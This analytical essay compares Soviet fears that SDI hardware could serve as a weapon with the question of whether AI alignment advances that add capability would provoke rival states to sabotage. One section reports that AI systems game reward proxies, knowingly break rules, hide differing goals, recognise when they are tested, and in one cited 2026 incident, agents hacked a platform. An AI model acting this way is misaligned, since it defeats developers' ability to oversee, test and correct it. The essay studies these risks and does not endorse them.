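# AI alignment techniques that add capability, compared with Soviet fears of the Strategic Defense Initiative as a weapon

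## Mutual vulnerability, missile defense and AI alignment

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States program, announced in 1983, to develop defenses against ballistic missiles, some of them based in space. Soviet leaders objected that a country with a working missile defense could attack without fearing retaliation, and they suspected that some of the hardware could also be used as a weapon. Alignment, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intends. Researchers work on it mainly to make AI safe, but some of their methods have also made AI more useful. Analysts of AI strategy disagree about whether rival states would sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects out of fears like the Soviet ones. The central question in the comparison is whether a protective technology destabilizes a rivalry more when it also increases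 its owner's power to attack.

### Why a defense can look like a threat

Under mutual vulnerability, each side can ruin the other no matter what the other does first, and this restrains both. Robert McNamara, then US secretary of defense, explained the idea in *Mutual Deterrence*, a 1967 speech in San Francisco. He said the United States deterred attack by keeping an "assured-destruction capability", meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker as a functioning society. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. On those figures, an attacker would have had to eliminate more than four-fifths of the alert force to bring the damage below that level.

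A first strike is an opening attack meant to destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate. McNamara insisted on this narrow sense because attacking first achieves nothing if the enemy can still strike back.

A missile shield that couldn't stop a full attack can still alarm the other side, because a first strike would leave it far fewer warheads to stop. Suppose one side has 1,000 warheads and its enemy has a shield that stops 80 percent of those launched. If all 1,000 are launched, 200 arrive. If the enemy has no shield but destroys 90 percent of the warheads on the ground, 100 arrive. If it does both, the effects multiply and only 20 arrive. Twenty nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, but a leader who expected war anyway might risk 20 but would never risk 200.

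The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), a release of the same speech, also includes McNamara's warning of an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which a heavy American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system would push the Soviets to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he had argued that the country would end up no safer after paying for all this. He tried the argument on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at the Glassboro summit in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified records, describes Kosygin as bemused. The September speech also announced a limited ABM deployment against China, which shows that McNamara's own government was not wholly persuaded either.

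Five years later, both governments accepted this logic by signing the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty. It barred each side from defending its whole territory. Each could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each; a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Article V banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary on the treaty, each country left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through. The preamble justified limits on defenses as a way to help curb the race in offensive arms. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in the early 2000s. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits it with helping to make later cuts in both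 arsenals possible.

### Reagan's proposal and the Soviet answer

Reagan (1983), in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, proposed ending this arrangement. He said deterrence by threat of retaliation had worked but was a "sad commentary on the human condition", and he asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He committed the country only to research at first, within the limits of the ABM Treaty, and warned that the task might outlast the century. *'Star Wars' Plan Stirs Soviet Fears of U.S. Arms Superiority* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that supporters had come to imagine lasers and interceptor missiles, on the ground and in orbit, attacking enemy missiles from launch to descent. According to the Center for History and New Media, the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century and had no operable system.

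Reagan conceded in the speech that defenses paired with offensive systems could look like support for an aggressive policy. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, made that charge within days. US ambassador Hartman (1983) reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Andropov saw missile defense as a bid for a first-strike capability, and that the tone was the sharpest from the top Soviet leadership for some time.

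*Excerpts From Soviet Statements on BMD*, an appendix to a 1985 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, contains the fuller record (BMD stands for ballistic missile defense). Andropov argued that the United States would go on improving its offensive missiles, that a shield would then let it destroy whatever the Soviet Union fired back, and that the two together amounted to disarming the Soviet Union. Roald Sagdeyev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, did not expect the shield to work well. He thought this made matters worse, because commanders who knew it would let some missiles through might be tempted to strike first. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, added that two shields would be more dangerous than one, since each side could then hope to gain by striking first. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff,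 said the Soviet Union would respond by building up its offensive forces and adding defenses of its own.

These were public statements by a government that wanted SDI stopped, so they are poor evidence of what Soviet leaders privately believed. The Soviet Union also had its own missile defense around Moscow. But the argument does not depend on whether Soviet leaders believed it. It is McNamara's argument with the countries swapped, and the Los Angeles Times noted that American doctrine had for years treated strategic defenses as destabilizing for the same reason.

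### Alignment and loss of control

On the AI side, the danger begins in development. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behavior line by line, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe two ways training can miss its target. First, developers reward a system for scoring well on a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to score well. As evidence that systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, Rendall et al. cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Second, rewards shape what a system does but leave its reasons largely unknown. Systems with different goals can behave equally well in training and then behave differently in use. Testing is of limited help, because leading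 models can often tell when they are being tested.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system would need both the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at the necessary level, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

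Alignment affects an AI system's propensity to cause harm but not its capability to do so, and it doesn't prevent every kind of disaster. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system circumvents oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or fear falling behind. Better alignment might speed up the passive kind by making people trust the system more. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise treats misalignment as one cause among many. An alignment breakthrough, if one came, would therefore be more like a real missile shield, which gives partial protection, than a perfect one.

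### The destabilization argument

The Soviet complaint about SDI has a form that someone could also apply to AI:

1. A shared danger restrains both sides.
2. A protective technology would free one side from that danger.
3. The other side foresees this.
4. The other side therefore has reason to act first, or to build up, before the protection is in place.

| | Missile defense | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Nuclear retaliation, which would ruin whoever attacked | Loss of control of a very powerful AI system, which would harm its developer along with everyone else |
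| Protective technology | A shield that stops the retaliation | An alignment breakthrough that lets the developer keep control |
| What the rival foresees | An enemy that can attack and survive | An enemy that can push its AI to the limit and use it |
| What the rival might do | Strike early, or build more missiles | Sabotage the project, or race to match it |

American and Soviet officials made every step of the missile-defense argument themselves, but the AI version is partly an inference. Katzke and Futerman (2024) come closest to it in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, could break a rival's nuclear deterrent and so give the rival grounds for a preemptive attack. They also argue that losing control of such a system would threaten the state that built it. But they treat these dangers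 as successive barriers for a state that races to build superintelligence. It is a further inference that alignment plays the role of the shield, so that solving the control problem raises the risk of a preemptive attack.

The analogy fits premise 1 imperfectly. Soviet missiles restrained Washington because everybody believed the threat was real. The risk of losing control of AI restrains only a government that takes it seriously, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If fear of losing control isn't restraining any government, removing that fear won't change what governments do. Katzke and Futerman partly answer this by arguing that a state alert enough to want superintelligence for its military power should also be alert enough to fear losing control of it. But their argument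 describes how a consistent government would think, and actual governments may think differently.

The responses differ as well. Akhromeyev threatened a build-up, and Sagdeyev thought that extra missiles would cost less than the shield they would defeat. A state that has fallen behind in AI may have no similarly inexpensive response, particularly if the leader's systems are already speeding up their own improvement, and this would make sabotage more attractive to it than it was to Moscow.

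### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of AI deterrence relies on the threat of sabotage. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would threaten to disable the rival's project, they reasoned, and fear of this would restrain all sides.

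Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that MAIM deters by preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. Because the sabotage itself stops the feared development, MAIM can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They think such projects are vulnerable because data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists the possible attacks in order of severity, from cyberattacks and covert damage to data centers up to missile strikes and high-altitude nuclear detonations meant to burn out electronics.

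Delaney breaks the theory into three claims and gives each a personal probability: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (70 percent); expecting that, it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent); and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). The product is about 25 percent. The numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they show how several steps can each be likely while the combined result is unlikely. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals must be able to see each other's progress, which is hard. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, although they allow that an obvious runaway in the other side's AI could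 change that.

MAIM gives a rival two separate things to fear. One is a state that loses control of its AI, which Hendrycks and Khoja say would justifiably alarm even that state's allies. The other is a state that keeps control and uses its AI to dominate. Among the "superweapons" they imagine such a state acquiring is advanced anti-missile technology, so an AI lead might one day produce the very shield that SDI failed to deliver. (The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to defeat such a shield even if a superintelligence designed it.)

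An alignment breakthrough would make an uncontrolled AI less likely and an obedient AI used for domination more likely. Delaney regards the two outcomes as about equally bad for China. If Beijing agreed, the breakthrough would only make Washington more willing to finish a superintelligence, without making the finished system any worse from Beijing's point of view. A government that feared runaway AI more than American power would have reason to welcome the breakthrough. SDI gave the Soviets no comparable reason, because a shield over the United States protected nobody in Moscow. Delaney recommends more alignment research whether or not one favors MAIM, partly because it would shorten any pause in AI development that states had to agree on.

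### The extra premise

So far the protective technology has only protected. Soviet officials said SDI would do more than that, and called its components space-strike weapons because they might hit satellites and targets on the ground as well as missiles in flight. In AI, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a learned model of human preferences, made models more useful as well as safer. Both technologies appear to have a dual character, serving a protective and an offensive purpose at once. That suggests a fifth premise:

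5. The protective technology also adds to its owner's offensive power.

A rival who doubts that a missile shield will work can safely wait, but not if the same equipment could be used as a weapon even when it fails as a shield. Promises would also be less reassuring. Reagan said that the United States sought "neither military superiority nor political advantage" and worried about defenses paired with offensive systems, but a technology that can serve both purposes has that pairing built in. An alignment method that also made AI more capable would remove a developer's reason for caution while lengthening its lead.

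It could also matter very little. Andropov made his case in March 1983 without invoking weapons that fire from orbit. The United States already had offensive missiles, so the shield only had to weaken Soviet retaliation.

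## What Soviet officials feared SDI hardware could do

The fear that SDI's hardware could itself attack went beyond Andropov's argument. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) reports that the Soviet military coined the term "space-strike weapons" for this fear, and that the term was more than propaganda.

The historian Westwick thinks this fear of attack from space explains why Soviet leaders didn't simply wait for SDI to fail as a shield. Soviet scientists quickly pointed out that SDI would be very expensive and that decoys, faster-burning rockets or spinning missiles could probably defeat it. Yet Soviet leaders denounced SDI at every opportunity and made arms control depend on it.

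Soviet speakers used the term "space-strike weapons" loosely. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Sees ‘Star Wars’ Causing Tensions to Soar* reported that in November 1985 Gorbachev promised "an effective answer" if the United States deployed such weapons, by which he seems to have meant SDI in general. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* gives the term a narrower traditional meaning, systems that attack the Earth from space. So an official who denounced space-strike weapons may have had in mind lasers that could attack Moscow from space, or just space-based missile defense, which the term made sound more alarming.

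### Ground targets, satellites and sensors

Soviet officials feared attack on the ground because SDI was researching directed-energy weapons, which include lasers and particle beams. Westwick describes a 25-megawatt laser in orbit. If it could put a kilojoule of energy on each square centimeter of a rising missile, it might put a similar amount on a target below, which is more than enough to start fires or kill people. American weapon designers were also discussing nuclear devices that would channel an explosion's energy in one direction. In one scenario, a one-kiloton bomb in a very high orbit would hit an area bigger than Moscow with microwaves strong enough to ruin electronics.

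Whether or not they would have worked, beam weapons worried Soviet officers because they would strike without warning. A Soviet general, G. G. Batenin, told a disarmament meeting in Italy in 1986 that the General Staff "would have no time to make key decisions". Beams also worried them, Westwick adds, because they didn't fit the existing theory of deterrence. A Soviet leader could credibly threaten to destroy New York if Moscow were destroyed, but the same threat would be much harder to believe if a beam had only burnt out electronics. A beam weapon might therefore have weakened Soviet deterrence without stopping any missiles.

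It was easier to imagine SDI hardware attacking satellites. The Soviet Union had possessed a working anti-satellite weapon for over a decade, and a system that could hit a warhead in space could presumably hit a satellite, which follows a predictable path. An attacker planning a first strike would want to destroy the other side's warning and communication satellites. But SDI was not the main source of this worry. In August 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against space weapons and suspended its own anti-satellite tests, and Podvig finds that both steps continued earlier Soviet efforts. The American weapon that the Soviet Union directly imitated was a rocket launched from a fighter aircraft, which was not part of SDI. Moscow approved its own version, Kontakt, two weeks after the second American test in 1984.

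There is much less evidence of Soviet fears about SDI's sensors than about its lasers. SDI needed sensors to follow thousands of warheads, and it needed battle management, meaning the computers and communications that would match interceptors to targets. The same equipment might help an attacker, for example by showing which enemy silos had already fired and which were still worth hitting. This inference is plausible, but there is little sign that Soviet officials made it. Westwick's evidence is almost all about beams. The closest example may be a 1983 complaint by Marshal Dmitry Ustinov, the defense minister, that the United States had set up a command to run its military space systems. FitzGerald (1987), in *Soviet Views on SDI*, quotes it as an example of Soviet alarm about American preparations for war in space. Ustinov objected to the command and did not mention sensors.

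### The evidence that they meant it

Scientists gave the earliest detailed statement of these fears. In 1983 a study group under Sagdeyev and the defense analyst Andrei Kokoshin drafted a report on space-based missile defense. They warned that such a system could also serve "as a direct weapon of attack, moreover precisely for dealing a first strike". The version they published in 1984 had a chapter on hitting ground targets from space, where they argued that beams would be especially useful at the start of a war for blinding command centers and disrupting communications.

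Sagdeyev doubted that the shield would work well but still put his name to a warning about the hardware. These views are consistent because stopping nearly every missile in a massive attack is far harder than damaging a few command posts.

It is harder to say how much the report reveals about Soviet policy. The CIA's *Soviet Directed Energy Weapons* (1985) called the published version a propaganda tool and observed that it circulated widely in the West but attracted little attention in the Soviet Union. The CIA was writing during an American political fight over SDI and had its own reasons to discount Soviet critics. Still, the copy of the 1983 draft that Westwick cites comes from the papers of the American physicist Hans Bethe, so even the draft reached a foreign reader and can't be treated as a record of secret deliberations.

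Soviet negotiating positions are better evidence. Westwick finds that they consistently had three aims:

- a ban on anti-satellite weapons;
- a ban on missile defenses based in space;
- a ban on weapons "designed for hitting targets in the atmosphere and on earth from space".

The separate demand about targets on Earth suggests that someone in Moscow took the danger seriously. A ban on space-based defenses would have been enough for a government that worried only about its missiles getting through.

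The demand may have come from a fairly small group. General Nikolai Chervov, whom Westwick counts among the main believers in the offensive threat, headed the General Staff department that helped finalize arms-control documents. The demand also predated SDI as a working program. The treaty the Soviet Union proposed in August 1983 already covered the use of force from space against the Earth. Podvig finds that the political leadership, the military and the defense industry did not yet appreciate the scale of Reagan's program or the technologies in it.

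Soviet suspicion of American activity in space went back further. FitzGerald notes that Soviet authors had described American space weapons in books and pamphlets since the 1960s and had long watched the space shuttle for military uses. In an earlier version of the same research, Podvig (2013) wrote that SDI's reliance on space-based components convinced Soviet leaders that these concerns were justified.

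Gorbachev wrote to Reagan about this fear on 10 June 1985 (*Gorbachev to Reagan*, Gorbachev 1985). He first argued, in discussing the ABM Treaty, that a large missile defense would destabilize the situation and lead both sides to build more nuclear weapons. He then raised "another aspect" of the program, which he thought the public had overlooked. The Americans talked about defense, he wrote, but were developing a new offensive weapon for use in space. He asked what difference it made whether missiles or lasers carried out "a first disarming strike", except that lasers could do it "practically instantly".

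Gorbachev's letter to Reagan was private, which makes it somewhat better evidence than a speech. But the passage is one paragraph of a long letter, in which Gorbachev also falsely told Reagan that the Soviet Union was not developing attack weapons for space. Shultz, the US secretary of state, forwarded the letter with the comment that at first glance it contained nothing particularly new (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*). By the Geneva summit that November, according to Westwick, Gorbachev's persistence had made an impression on Shultz. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser, told him that the Soviet concern was "not entirely misplaced".

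At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan separated the two Soviet complaints about SDI more clearly than Soviet officials usually did. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the afternoon of 11 October, he told Gorbachev he understood the Soviets to fear both that the United States might attack them with SDI itself and that it might strike first with missiles and then use SDI to stop the retaliation. Gorbachev addressed neither point in his reply. He said SDI was not at present "of military concern" to the Soviet Union, which would respond to it in a different way. He was troubled instead by having to persuade his people and his allies to accept deep cuts in weapons while the ABM Treaty was collapsing.

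He argued along the same lines the next day. In the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for 12 October, he asked both sides to keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine tests of space-based components to laboratories. He complained that one side might keep weapons "under the guise of defensive weapons", but he based his argument on the treaty. His demand doesn't show which danger worried him more, since a laboratory limit would have restricted a laser aimed at cities as much as one aimed at missiles.

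Gorbachev's public remarks after the Reykjavik talks failed in October 1986 don't make clear which danger of SDI he considered greatest. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that he insisted the main danger was political, because SDI would breed suspicion, and that he mentioned new types of weapons as a further danger. FitzGerald, who cited only publications meant for Soviet readers, wrote that Gorbachev saw the main danger as the attempt to put offensive weapons in space and so gain military superiority. He may have been adjusting the message to his audience, or he may never have ranked the dangers very carefully.

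### Other reasons to object

When Soviet commentators called SDI offensive, they mostly meant that the shield could weaken retaliation. FitzGerald finds that they saw SDI as offensive mainly because of American intentions. They accused Washington of seeking "military superiority", by which they meant the ability to strike first and escape a devastating reply. Alexei Arbatov, a specialist on US-Soviet military issues, repeated Andropov's argument in 1984, writing that means of protection "turn into their very opposite" when they can blunt a counterstrike. A few officials were more specific. Marshal Sergei Sokolov, Ustinov's successor as defense minister, described SDI as camouflage for developing a new class of weapon, "a space strike weapon". But a Soviet author who called SDI offensive did not necessarily fear an attack from orbit.

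Westwick summarizes several other explanations that Western analysts offered. One was that Soviet leaders respected American engineering. They had watched the United States produce one new technology after another, from the atomic bomb to the cruise missile, and a shield that looked impossible might be next. Gorbachev told Reagan that he was not afraid of "falling behind technologically", though he had reason to say so even if he was. Soviet experts were less impressed. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons production, asked a panel under Velikhov to assess beam weapons, and the panel concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Sagdeyev later said that the Russians had "overbought" SDI, even if the Americans had oversold it.

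Soviet officials also felt betrayed. The Soviet Union had pursued missile defenses in the 1960s, then accepted the American case against them and signed the ABM Treaty, and now an American president was rejecting that case. Gorbachev's emphasis on the treaty, both in the letter and at Reykjavik, fits this explanation well. The explanation American analysts favored most was prestige. Soviet leaders believed they had earned equality with the United States in 1945, then lost it because of the American atomic bomb. They had regained it through great sacrifice, and SDI threatened to take it away again. This explanation is hard to test, because a leader who felt humiliated would probably have talked about stability and treaties anyway.

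The weapons ministries had a more practical interest. Podvig, drawing on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defense industry, finds that the industry was enthusiastic about SDI because it could use the American program to advance its own projects. On 15 July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programs: D-20, which covered ground-based missile defenses, and SK-1000, which covered space-based missile defenses and anti-satellite weapons. Most of the projects in them already existed. The Ministry of General Machine Building, which built missiles and spacecraft, even put the Mir space station into SK-1000, probably to secure more reliable funding. The government did not commit to deploying any system from either program.

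These institutions also had a reason to encourage the fear of space-strike weapons. Westwick identifies the ministry's central analysis institute, TsNIIMash, as a main source of the "hotheads," one Soviet laser scientist's term for those who believed in SDI's offensive potential. The institute wanted to build battle stations, which gave it an incentive to believe that the Americans were building them too. Its staff may have been sincere, but the leadership would have heard a more alarming account than the evidence justified.

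Propaganda certainly played some part. The CIA considered public criticism the cheapest and least risky way for Moscow to undermine support for SDI in Congress. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that when a different Gorbachev letter appeared in July 1985, Western diplomats saw it as an attempt to seize the propaganda initiative before the Geneva summit. FitzGerald tried to exclude propaganda by using only officially approved publications for Soviet readers, reasoning that a government can't mislead its own officers on a large scale just to fool foreigners. This method is imperfect because it admitted *Pravda*, which Western analysts like FitzGerald read closely.

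A private remark is more persuasive evidence that the fear was real. In March 1986, according to an aide's memoir that Westwick cites, Gorbachev asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" If they had invented the fear for foreigners, he would not have needed to talk them out of it. However, the remark doesn't show which danger they feared.

### Skif and Polyus

Soviet engineers knew that a laser in orbit could be a weapon because they were trying to build one. Work on Skif, a space-based laser for destroying satellites, began in 1976, seven years before Reagan's SDI speech. The government decision that year referred to weapons for combat "in space and from space". The Energia design bureau also drew up plans for armed space stations, including one to strike targets on the ground. Five weeks after Gorbachev told Reagan that his country was not developing space-strike weapons,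 the Soviet government approved SK-1000, a program that included studies of them.

The Soviet effort on the ground was also large. The CIA estimated that 10,000 Soviet scientists and engineers were working on lasers for weapons, and it believed that one ground-based laser could already damage some American satellites. The agency also pointed out that Velikhov and several other signatories of a 1983 open letter against SDI had helped develop missile defenses.

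By 1984 Skif had produced no hardware, because nobody had a suitable laser. The ministry ordered a demonstration spacecraft that would carry a laser from an aircraft project. The decisions of July 1985 brought the first flight forward to 1986, which meant launching something closer to a mock-up. This spacecraft, called Skif-DM or Polyus, was 37 meters long and weighed 80 tons. It was too big for the nose of its rocket, so engineers strapped it to the side. By late 1986 they had added a radar and a low-power laser for tracking, a set of targets to release in orbit, and a system for venting a future laser's exhaust without recoil.

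After Reykjavik, Soviet leaders became more concerned about how the Polyus flight would affect their campaign against American space weapons. In February 1987 a state commission removed everything that could resemble a weapon test, including experiments in which Polyus would have tracked its own targets with a radar and a weak laser, neither of which could have destroyed anything. This may be the best indication that Soviet officials regarded sensors as part of a weapon, though these sensors were their own.

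The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 the rocket performed well, but Polyus failed to reach orbit and fell into the Pacific. Westwick blames a faulty guidance sensor, which left the spacecraft upside down when it fired its engines, while Podvig blames a software error. By September all work on the next spacecraft had stopped.

Westwick treats Polyus as a sign that the Soviet Union was still preoccupied with SDI in 1987. Podvig, however, finds no direct evidence in his documents that SDI caused the revival of Skif in 1984. He thinks the more likely cause was that its rocket, the Energiya, was nearly ready, although SDI probably made it easier for the industry to lobby for such projects. Polyus is better evidence that Soviet officials could imagine an attack from space than that SDI gave them the idea.

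### How much the fear explains

Podvig argues more broadly that SDI influenced Soviet decisions much less than either its supporters or its critics have assumed. Kataev's notes list about 20 meetings of the Military Industrial Commission in the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could not link the topics of any of them to Reagan's proposal. Internal Soviet estimates did not specifically consider SDI until about 1985. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders treated SDI in negotiations as an obstacle to the cuts in offensive weapons that they wanted. They never offered to trade their missiles for limits on it.

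Kataev's papers are limited evidence about fear because they come from the part of the government that built weapons, and Podvig writes that the industry normally ignored questions of strategic stability. A general's fear of an attack from orbit might not appear in its files. But if that fear had been widespread among senior officials, it should have affected what the Soviet Union built and what it asked for, and most of what Podvig found has other explanations.

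Another test of what Soviet leaders feared is when they backed away from opposing SDI. If they mainly feared lasers in orbit, they should have kept up their opposition until the Americans gave up on lasers. If they mainly feared that SDI would stop their own missiles, they should have relaxed once they had a way to get the missiles through.

Podvig's account supports the view that Soviet officials feared mainly that SDI could stop their missiles. On 14 October 1986, two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and industry to speed up work on countermeasures. The plans were ready by July 1987. Engineers proposed missiles that would burn out faster or spin, and missiles that would split into as many as ten separate second stages early in flight, giving a defense many more targets. They also proposed fairly cheap weapons for destroying SDI's satellites. Podvig argues that these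 plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions, and that they effectively dropped the issue of SDI at the Washington summit later in 1987. Gorbachev told Reagan there that he thought SDI was a waste of money and wouldn't work.

Spinning a missile can help protect it from a laser, but does nothing to protect Moscow. If countermeasures like this reassured Soviet leaders, they had probably worried mainly about losing their ability to retaliate. The anti-satellite weapons make this inference slightly less certain, because they could have destroyed an orbiting laser whatever its target, but only if they reached it before it fired.

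Westwick dates the decisive retreat later, to 1989. He accepts that Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles depend on SDI in early 1987, but points out that the Soviet Union kept linking SDI to cuts in long-range weapons. At the Moscow summit in May 1988, Gorbachev still objected that SDI could lead to space-based weapons capable of hitting targets on Earth. (The source for this is Gorbachev's memoirs, and Westwick elsewhere complains that histories of SDI rely too heavily on memoirs.) By 1989, American officials had recognized that beam weapons were a long way off and had shifted the program to small rocket interceptors called "brilliant pebbles", which posed no threat to the ground.

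That sequence would make sense if fear of beams had kept the opposition going, but other things changed at the same time. The United States was cutting its commitment to SDI. Gorbachev had replaced much of the old leadership, and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, made the concession without the usual approval of the agency heads who set arms-control policy, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB.

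At least some generals and weapons institutes did fear that SDI could be used offensively, and this fear probably explains a modest part of the Soviet reaction. It best explains why negotiators asked for a separate ban on weapons that could hit the Earth from space, and it helps explain why some officials stayed alarmed after scientists told them the shield would leak. Westwick's claim is similarly limited, since he calls it one factor among several that historians have neglected. But Andropov attacked SDI before anyone in Moscow had studied its hardware, and at Reykjavik Gorbachev fought over the ABM Treaty. Soviet leaders would probably have opposed SDI almost as strongly if it had consisted of small interceptors from the beginning.

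## Whether SDI hardware could have worked as a weapon

Working SDI hardware could almost certainly have destroyed satellites. Whether it could have hit anything on the ground depended on its design. Air stops most of the beams that American laboratories were studying, and a small interceptor falling from orbit would burn up. Lasers of certain wavelengths can pass through air, but physicists disagreed about how much damage they could do.

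### Heating a target from orbit

A 25-megawatt laser in orbit that lights up a spot one meter across would deliver about 3.2 kilojoules per second to each square centimeter. Caroline Herzenberg, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, wrote in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1986) that about 80 joules per square centimeter would start fires in a city. This laser would deliver that in a fortieth of a second. A solid-fueled missile could probably survive up to 10 kilojoules per square centimeter, according to a background paper from the Office of Technology Assessment (1984), so the laser would take about three seconds to destroy it. A laser built to destroy such missiles could therefore deliver over a hundred times the energy per square centimeter needed to start fires.

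These figures ignore losses, and a spot only one meter wide requires an excellent mirror. Diffraction spreads even a perfect laser beam by an angle, in radians, of about 1.2 times the wavelength divided by the mirror's diameter. Analysts most often discussed a laser that combined hydrogen and fluorine and gave off infrared light with a wavelength of 2.7 microns (millionths of a meter). With a ten-meter mirror, its spot would widen by 32 centimeters for every 1,000 kilometers and reach one meter at about 3,000 kilometers. With a one-meter mirror, the spot at that distance would be ten times as wide and the light a hundred times weaker, so delivering a kilojoule would take half a minute.

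Nobody had the kind of laser an SDI weapon would have needed. The mirror for NASA's Space Telescope was 2.5 meters across and didn't have to withstand the heat and vibration of a weapon. The Pentagon's Alpha project aimed to build a laser of a few megawatts that would operate only on the ground. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures imply that even a 20-megawatt laser with a ten-meter mirror would have been about 100,000 times as bright as the one on the Air Force's flying laser laboratory.

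A laser for attacking the ground might still have come before a laser for defense. A defense against 1,400 missiles launched together would have about 150 seconds to destroy them. Most of its satellites would be in the wrong part of the world, so the office's example needed 160 lasers in orbit to have 15 in position. An attacker could begin with a few lasers, choose the moment and use a much weaker beam. *President Reagan's Foolish Strategic Offense Initiative* (Patent, 1986) reports a similar argument from Robert English of the Committee for National Security, that an attacking laser wouldn't need to detect incoming missiles or run the very complex software of a defense. The argument is convincing for arson or intimidation, but less so for a first strike, which has to hit a great many targets at nearly the same time.

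### Which beams reach the ground

Light from a hydrogen-fluoride laser would not have reached Moscow. Most of it gets down to about 10 kilometers, but the air below that absorbs too much of it. This hardly mattered for missile defense, because a missile would have climbed higher than that before the laser was ready to fire. Designers could have replaced the hydrogen with deuterium, a heavier and more expensive isotope, to get light at 3.8 microns, which passes through air more easily. The same mirror would then produce a spot with twice the area, so starting a fire would take twice as long, which is still a small fraction of a second.

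The X-ray laser, which would have drawn its energy from a nuclear explosion, was even less suited to hitting the ground. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that missiles below about 80 kilometers would be safe from it. A very intense X-ray beam can pass through air by stripping electrons from the atoms in its path, but the beam is that intense only near the laser. An X-ray laser fired from inside the atmosphere might therefore hit something in space, but one fired from space couldn't hit anything inside the atmosphere. Neutral particle beams, which are streams of fast-moving atoms, wouldn't have worked below about 160 kilometers, where even very thin air strips the atoms of their electrons and the Earth's magnetic field then bends them off course.

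The proposed nuclear device that would channel its energy into microwaves is harder to dismiss, because microwaves pass through air and cloud. Edward Teller, the physicist who helped interest Reagan in missile defense, wrote to him in July 1982 that beam weapons in space could "comprehensively devastate both civilian and military equipment" across large areas. But nobody had built what Teller described, and he was often too optimistic about weapons of this kind.

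The most plausible threat to targets on the ground came from ground-based lasers, which would have sent visible or ultraviolet light up to mirrors in space. In the office's example, a 400-megawatt laser on an American mountaintop shines on a relay mirror at high altitude, which passes the beam to a five-meter mirror within range of the Soviet missile fields. Only about a tenth of the power reaches the missile, but it lands on a spot half a meter wide and destroys the missile in half a second. The Los Angeles Times' *SDI, a Two-Edged Sword*, an opinion article from December 1986, noted that a beam able to go up through the atmosphere can also come back down.

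In clear weather, a laser beam loses a modest share of its light on the way down through the atmosphere. Herzenberg estimated that over 75 percent of the light at a well-chosen wavelength could get through if the laser pointed straight down, and over 60 percent at a steep slant. Turbulence would widen a 32-centimeter spot by about 5 centimeters and reduce the energy per square centimeter by about a third. Turbulence is a far greater problem for a beam leaving the ground, because a small distortion at the start grows over thousands of kilometers. The office thought a ground-based laser would need a mirror with tens of thousands of adjustable segments to correct for this distortion.

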